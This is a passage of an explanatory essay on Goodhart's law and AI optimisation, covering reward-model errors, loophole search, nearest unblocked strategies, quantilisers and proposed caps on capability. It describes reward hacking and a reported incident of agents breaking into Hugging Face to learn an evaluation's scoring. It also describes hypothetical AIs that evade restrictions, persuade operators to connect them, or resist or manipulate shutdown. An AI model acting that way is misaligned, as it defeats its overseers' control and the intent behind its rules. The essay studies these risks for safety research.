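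The responses with huge errors might also be disastrous instead of average. The first policy raises the probability of a one-in-100-million event to one in 1,000. A divergence of 0.015 bits means that no event can become more than about 7 percentage points likelier, but the expected harm also depends on how bad the event is, which the divergence doesn't measure. A cap on bits therefore limits harm only if there is also a limit to how bad an outcome can be, or if the worst outcomes start out so rare that they remain too rare to matter under the cap.

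The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched for texts that one of the models would overrate. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, with a divergence of 13 nats. They couldn't search every possible text, and later reward models may behave differently.

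When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, more selection pressure keeps improving true quality, provided quality has no upper limit. This seems to conflict with the falls in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments depended on quality, because the features that inflated the reward model's scores also made responses worse. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can make selection less effective. If they occur only among middling responses, strong selection ends up choosing middling responses that scored too high by chance.

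This dependence can matter more than how heavy the tails are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had concluded that whether over-optimising is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal, and gave an example in which large gaps tend to occur where true quality is low. Average true quality starts at 1. If the chance of a gap larger than x falls as 1/x², selecting only proxy scores above 100 reduces average true quality to about 1/10,000. With a lighter tail, where the chance falls as 1/x³, the same selection reduces it even further, to about 1/1,000,000.

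### Does maximising a proxy always end badly?

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave a general argument that maximising an imperfect proxy can make the world worse. In their model, the world has several valuable features and limited resources, and the proxy counts only some of the features. Maximising the proxy takes resources from every feature it leaves out, until each is as low as it can go. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts this result but disputes the conditions under which maximising a proxy makes the world worse.

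In one of Neth's examples, true value is happiness plus beauty (x + y), the proxy is happiness alone, and a resource limit keeps 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20, with neither feature below zero. Maximising the proxy leads to 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This lowers true value from 6 to 4.25 for someone who started with 3 units of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 for someone who started with 2 of each. Even unlimited pressure on the proxy can therefore be better than doing nothing, depending on the starting point.

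Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem guarantees a loss only if the neglected features can fall far enough, and its main condition excludes any measure of value with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a different condition, that at least one neglected feature matters so much that the present state is better than any state in which that feature is at its minimum. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than they are now. The condition is plausible for many things people care about, but the result covers only the end of the process, not how much pressure is safe or whether true value rises before it falls.

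Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, compare the result with an ideal rather than with the starting point. They adapt an economic model of employees who neglect the parts of a job that nobody measures. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, guided partly by the evaluator's score and partly by what the designer wants. It always does worse than an agent guided only by the designer's wishes, and under mild conditions it puts too little effort into whatever the score leaves out.

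The loss from an incomplete score may be small. Suppose two aspects matter equally, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the score covers only one. An agent that gives equal weight to the score and the designer's goal spends 80 per cent of its effort on the measured aspect, but total quality is only 5 per cent below the ideal. Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because tools can interact. If every tool and every pair of tools needs its own check, 10 tools require 55 checks and 100 tools require 5,050. Evaluators who add only one check per tool will cover a shrinking share of what matters.

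In the same example, doubling the agent's effort improves both aspects of quality, but giving the score more influence improves the measured aspect and worsens the other. A more powerful agent can therefore produce better results when guided by an imperfect score, even though giving that score more influence over the same agent makes its results worse.

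## Restricting a strong optimiser or building a weaker one

The panel can end up at rank 16 because a weaker agent set it freely, or because a stronger agent set it under a rule against the 15 best settings. If those 15 settings are dangerous, the two results are equally safe. But if the rule stopped working, the stronger agent would turn on all ten switches, while the weaker agent would behave as before.

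A rule can also fail while it is still in force. Suppose one option in 1,000 is a loophole that satisfies the rule's wording but defeats its purpose, and every loophole scores higher than any other option. Best-of-n will choose a loophole whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. In this section, optimisation pressure means how strongly a process selects for high scores.

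| Options searched | Loopholes: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% | 1% |

Closing nine loopholes in ten cuts the smallest search's risk of ending in a loophole tenfold, but the largest search still ends in one 63 per cent of the time. To reduce that risk to 1 per cent, whoever writes the rule can leave only one loophole per million options.

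People still have a good reason to want the larger search. If the quality of honest options follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages 3.9. A rule without loopholes would let people get that whole gain safely.

Tests may not reveal the difference in risk, because both searches will pass if the test problems contain no loopholes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that the four kinds of Goodhart's law tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation power, with the adversarial kind last. A system that behaves well while its search is weak may therefore behave badly once it has more computing power.

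### What would a looser limit be worth?

The loophole calculation assumes that the process gains by getting round the rule. Economists measure the gain from loosening a limit with a **shadow price**, how much the best achievable result improves when the limit is loosened by one unit.

Suppose a system with a budget of b achieves a value of 10√b. If somebody limits the budget to 25, the value is 50. The slope of the curve is 5/√b, so the shadow price at that limit is 1, meaning that another unit of budget would add about 1 to the value. If the system could instead reach its maximum value with 20 units, the shadow price would be zero, and the system would have no reason to seek a bigger budget.

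A system with a value of 100√b has a shadow price of 10 at the same budget. Its shadow price may be ten times as high because it is better at turning money into results, or because somebody wrote its utilities in smaller units, so the difference doesn't show that it pushes ten times as hard against the limit. Multiplying every utility by ten multiplies the shadow price by ten without changing any of the system's choices.

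One remedy is to compare the price with something else the system values, such as an hour of its time. If the first system's price is 1 and it values an hour at 0.5, it would give up two hours for another unit of budget. Multiplying all its utilities by ten makes the price 10 and the hour worth 5, so it would still give up two hours. A system that valued its project ten times as much, but still valued an hour at 0.5, would give up 20 hours.

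A shadow price applies only to small changes. Raising the budget from 25 to 100 increases the first system's value by 50, not by the 75 that a constant price of 1 would give. For a rule that is either on or off, one can compare the best results with and without it. On the panel, the stronger agent lost 4 bits under the rule and the weaker one lost 0.95.

How much the system would gain by getting past the limit also doesn't show whether it can. A mouse may badly want cheese behind glass but be unable to reach it. A restriction is most at risk when the system has a lot to gain from escaping it and searches widely enough to find a way.

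### When the best option is barred

Yudkowsky's argument about the "nearest unblocked strategy" explains why adding more rules may not help. If designers ban a system's favourite option, the system may choose the most similar option that the ban doesn't cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, sets out three premises:

1. The system searches for options that achieve some goal. Banning one option doesn't change what made it attractive, so similar options still score well.
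2. The domain is rich, meaning that it contains too many similar options for anyone to be sure of describing them all. Noughts and crosses isn't rich. Someone who bans the centre square can check that no other square serves almost the same purpose.
3. The designers can't specify exactly what they value in that domain. Chess is rich, but a program can have an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't need to keep adding rules about what counts as a good result.

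If all three hold, the problem should return each time the system becomes able to consider more options. In an example from Arbital, an AI with the goal of making people happy begins by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. Its programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on their list. Later it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and then to advertise the drug. After each penalty it goes back to being helpful, and the problem seems solved. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, the programmers can no longer edit it against its will.

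Suppose heroin scores 100, cocaine 99 and jokes 60. A 100-point penalty reduces heroin to zero, but it achieves little because the system loses only one point by switching to cocaine. Jokes become the best option only once the programmers have penalised everything that scores above 60, including options they haven't thought of. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* warns that the replacement may be just as dangerous as the original behaviour.

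Arbital points out that people do something similar when a new law bans a profitable practice and they adopt another that barely complies. It recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not, so that options nobody foresaw are forbidden by default. The permitted categories still need careful definitions, since one of them could contain a loophole.

Some restrictions work against any amount of optimisation pressure. In Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?*, engineers try to stop a secure device from leaking information by radio by ensuring that the radio signal has zero correlation with the device's internal signals. An adversary still recovers information by using more complicated statistics. If the engineers had ensured zero mutual information instead, no adversary could have learned anything from the radio signal.

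For example, suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak is its square. The correlation is zero, but a leak of 0 reveals the signal and a leak of 1 rules out 0. The mutual information is 0.92 bits. Zero mutual information would correspond to a loophole rate of exactly zero in the table, where searching more options makes no difference. But the guarantee covers only the radio signal, and the device might also leak information through its power cable.

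Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky on the Arbital page that the argument counts against building a system to maximise an explicit goal and then adding penalties for bad solutions. He expected such a system to fail for many reasons, so he doubted that sensible developers would build one. Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement was about whether advanced AI would maximise anything over a rich space of options. He thought Christiano expected a system to avoid this if it chose actions a human would approve of, but he bet that such a system would end up maximising too.

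### Rules that a system has no reason to evade

Yudkowsky's argument so far concerns restrictions that block a system from reaching a goal. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* holds that designers should never build a system that they then have to block in this way. It starts from the premises that everything a program computes results from its designers' choices, even if the program rewrites its own code, and that an AI plans by searching for strategies. If designers only disconnect an AI from the internet, it may still search for ways to reach the internet, and their plan depends on that search failing.

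The last premise is that nobody can list everything such a search might consider. An AI might send mobile-phone signals by varying how it uses its memory, or persuade an operator to connect it, and those are only the ideas people have already had. The conclusion is that designers should make sure the search never runs. They should still disconnect the AI, but only as a fallback, just as a nuclear power station has a containment building even though its reactor is designed not to melt down.

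Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes three ways to keep an AI from misusing the internet. A directed AI uses it well because it wants good results and understands which actions produce them. A limited AI doesn't plan in that domain until its programmers permit it. An opposed AI would misuse the connection if it weren't blocked. The shadow price of a block on misuse is positive for an opposed AI and zero for a directed one. Arbital also proposes an "omnipotence test" of whether an AI would cause a disaster if it suddenly became all-powerful and all-knowing. The test assesses what the optimiser would do without any constraints.

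One reply to the argument for weaker optimisers is that a system's preferences can include the rule. A panel agent that ranks all the barred settings last gains nothing if the owner drops the rule, so making it better at searching wouldn't increase the pressure on the rule.

Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* aims at something like this. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. A model that had fully adopted this ranking would gain nothing by working around a rule, because it would prefer to fail honestly. But a written code doesn't guarantee that a trained model will adopt the ranking, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published.

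The model would also have to rank options by how well they serve the rule's purpose. If it ranks them by whether they satisfy the rule's wording, the loopholes in the table still rank highest, and a wider search still finds them.

Arbital's discussion of a shutdown button shows how hard it is to get such preferences right. An AI asked to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off. If its designers make it want the button to exist, it may still want nobody to press it. If they make it want the button pressed whenever its operators want it pressed, it may try to influence what the operators want. If they make it want to shut down once somebody presses the button, it may first create another program to fetch the coffee. Arbital describes implementing the principle as a major open problem.

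### How widely do trained models search?

Another reply is that training a model on a score may not produce one that searches widely for ways to raise it. The agents described earlier, which ignored complete solutions planted in front of them, are some evidence for this.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, explain why training falls short of its objective. They divide the gap between a trained model's loss on real-world data and the lowest possible loss into three parts:

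gap = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

Approximation error arises because no finite model can represent every function. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will face. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best fit to those data. Stopping early can produce a model that does better on new data than the best fit would, which makes the optimisation error negative, so Maier and colleagues aren't quite right that none of the three errors can be negative. The total gap can't be negative, though, and they are surely right that it is hardly ever zero.

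They see this as a reason for more caution. The trained model's behaviour differs from its objective, and the objective differs from what the developers wanted, so further optimisation acts on two imperfect targets. They also argue that restrictions rule out some high-scoring behaviour, so strong optimisation tends to favour behaviour that resists them. Since nobody can predict when results will start getting worse, they call for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Their argument assumes that strong pressure will probably lead to severe failure by default, which they call plausible but don't prove. The outcome depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the goal, as the previous section showed.

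In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently with the main aim of learning how the evaluation was scored. This is evidence that capable agents sometimes look beyond their assigned environment for information about a score, and that a restriction can fail when they do. The incident doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work, where breaking into computers is further from the assigned task. It also doesn't show whether weaker agents, or equally strong agents that aimed to keep to the restriction, would have behaved better, because that would require comparing them under the same conditions.

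### Choosing from the top tenth

If rules are unreliable, designers can reduce the optimiser's pressure instead. In Arbital's *Mild optimization*, someone asks an AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops, whereas a strong one might use all the matter it can reach to make it slightly more certain that at least one car is pink.

An AI whose utility is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise gains nothing from additional pink cars, but it still prefers a plan with a 99.99 per cent chance of success to one with a 99.9 per cent chance. A satisficing AI would instead accept any plan that meets a threshold, such as a 95 per cent chance of success. But extreme plans also meet that threshold, and so does building a separate AI that maximises the chance of success.

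Jessica Taylor's **quantiliser** starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market. The AI might cause a crash because nobody told it not to. If people rarely trade in ways that cause crashes, a quantiliser based on their trades will rarely do so either.

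Suppose γ(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution. The quantiliser gives an action in the top fraction a probability of γ(a)/q and every other action a probability of zero. (If an action falls across the boundary, only part of its probability counts.) No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

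Picking from the top 10 per cent therefore multiplies any expected harm by at most 10, and picking from the top 1 per cent by at most 100. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* compares this to choosing at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. You will probably be safe without inspecting any.

If one option in 1,000 is a loophole, a quantiliser that picks at random from the top 10 per cent chooses a loophole 1 per cent of the time, even if it has ranked millions of options. Best-of-10 carries almost the same risk and also makes no option more than ten times as likely, but it chooses an option from the top tenth only 65 per cent of the time, while the quantiliser always does. According to MIRI, quantilising is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

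The bound applies only if the hidden effects are all costs. *when to use quantilization* describes the original setting as one in which anything the designers left out of the utility function can only make things worse. Suppose instead that half of the base distribution's actions have a hidden cost of 10 and the other half have a hidden benefit of 10. The average hidden cost is zero, so the bound for a quantiliser with q = 0.5, which is twice that average, would also be zero. But the quantiliser might choose only from the costly half, and its expected hidden cost would then be 10.

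The base distribution also has to be safe. If one in 1,000 of its actions is disastrous, as many as one in ten of the top 1 per cent could be. According to Arbital, a quantiliser will also tend to fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very unlikely under the base distribution.

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers also do badly in repeated games. Suppose an action is harmless once but disastrous ten times in a row, and the base distribution chooses it with probability one in ten at each step, so that the probability of disaster is one in 10 billion. If the action ranks highest, a quantiliser that picks from the top 10 per cent at every step will choose it all ten times. Quantilising whole ten-step plans would raise the probability of disaster by at most a factor of 10, but it would leave only 3.3 bits of selection for all ten decisions together. Researchers have since developed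 versions for sequences of decisions, and other work on soft optimisation proposes setting q according to how reliable the proxy is.

Unlike a satisficer, a quantiliser has no special reason to build a maximiser. If people would hardly ever build one, doing so is unlikely under the base distribution and remains fairly unlikely in the top tenth. Arbital describes this as the key advance, because a mild optimiser that hands its work to a strong one isn't mild in any useful sense.

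Even so, a quantiliser that selects mildly isn't necessarily a weak system. It may need an excellent model of the world to rank actions well, and a much stronger optimiser could use the same model. Changing q from 0.1 to one in a billion would make the quantiliser select about as strongly as picking the best of a billion sampled actions, so whoever can change q controls how dangerous the system is.

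### A cap on capability

A more drastic approach is to limit the capability of the systems companies build. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient to pass each one.

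The proposal would apply even to an AI that had fully adopted its designers' rules. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the proposal's warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is a reason to limit an optimiser's strength as well as shape its goals, particularly if people can't check what a much more capable system is doing.

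Altman and Brockman suggest **perplexity** as a measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed on 22 November. A pretrained language model assigns a probability to each fragment of text that might come next. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, and perplexity is the loss with the logarithm undone. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own private code was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems once that loss fell to about 0.76. With natural logarithms, those figures correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1, as if the model were choosing among that many equally likely fragments.

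A language model's loss equals the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence of the text from the model's predictions, so it measures how well the model predicts, not how strongly it selects. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a loophole and gets the highest score. If the model writes 10 answers to a question and the highest-scoring one is chosen, the chance of choosing a loophole is about 1 per cent. With 10,000 answers, the chance is nearly 100 per cent, although the model's perplexity is the same.

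Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan raised a similar problem with training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but noted that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to the Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures give OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 the same loss of about 0.904 but capability scores of 127 and 142.5.

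Kaplan argued that if companies agreed to cap only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". This is another case of the nearest unblocked strategy, with the companies as the optimisers. The cap could also replace one kind of strength with another, since the models would be no better at predicting text but would have had more training towards high scores.

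Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models would keep improving under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading companies' models follow the same trend, the cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether they do, especially if a cap pushed companies to put more effort into everything except pretraining.

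A limit on computing power has a gap too, because it would miss gains from using that power more efficiently. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. Mowshowitz also quotes a METR employee who thinks it is better than tracking computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such efficiency gains. Perplexity would reflect those gains if they improved pretraining.

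Enforcement is also difficult. Kaplan warned that the companies' scores aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Kaplan's post suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, where they could look at more than a single score.
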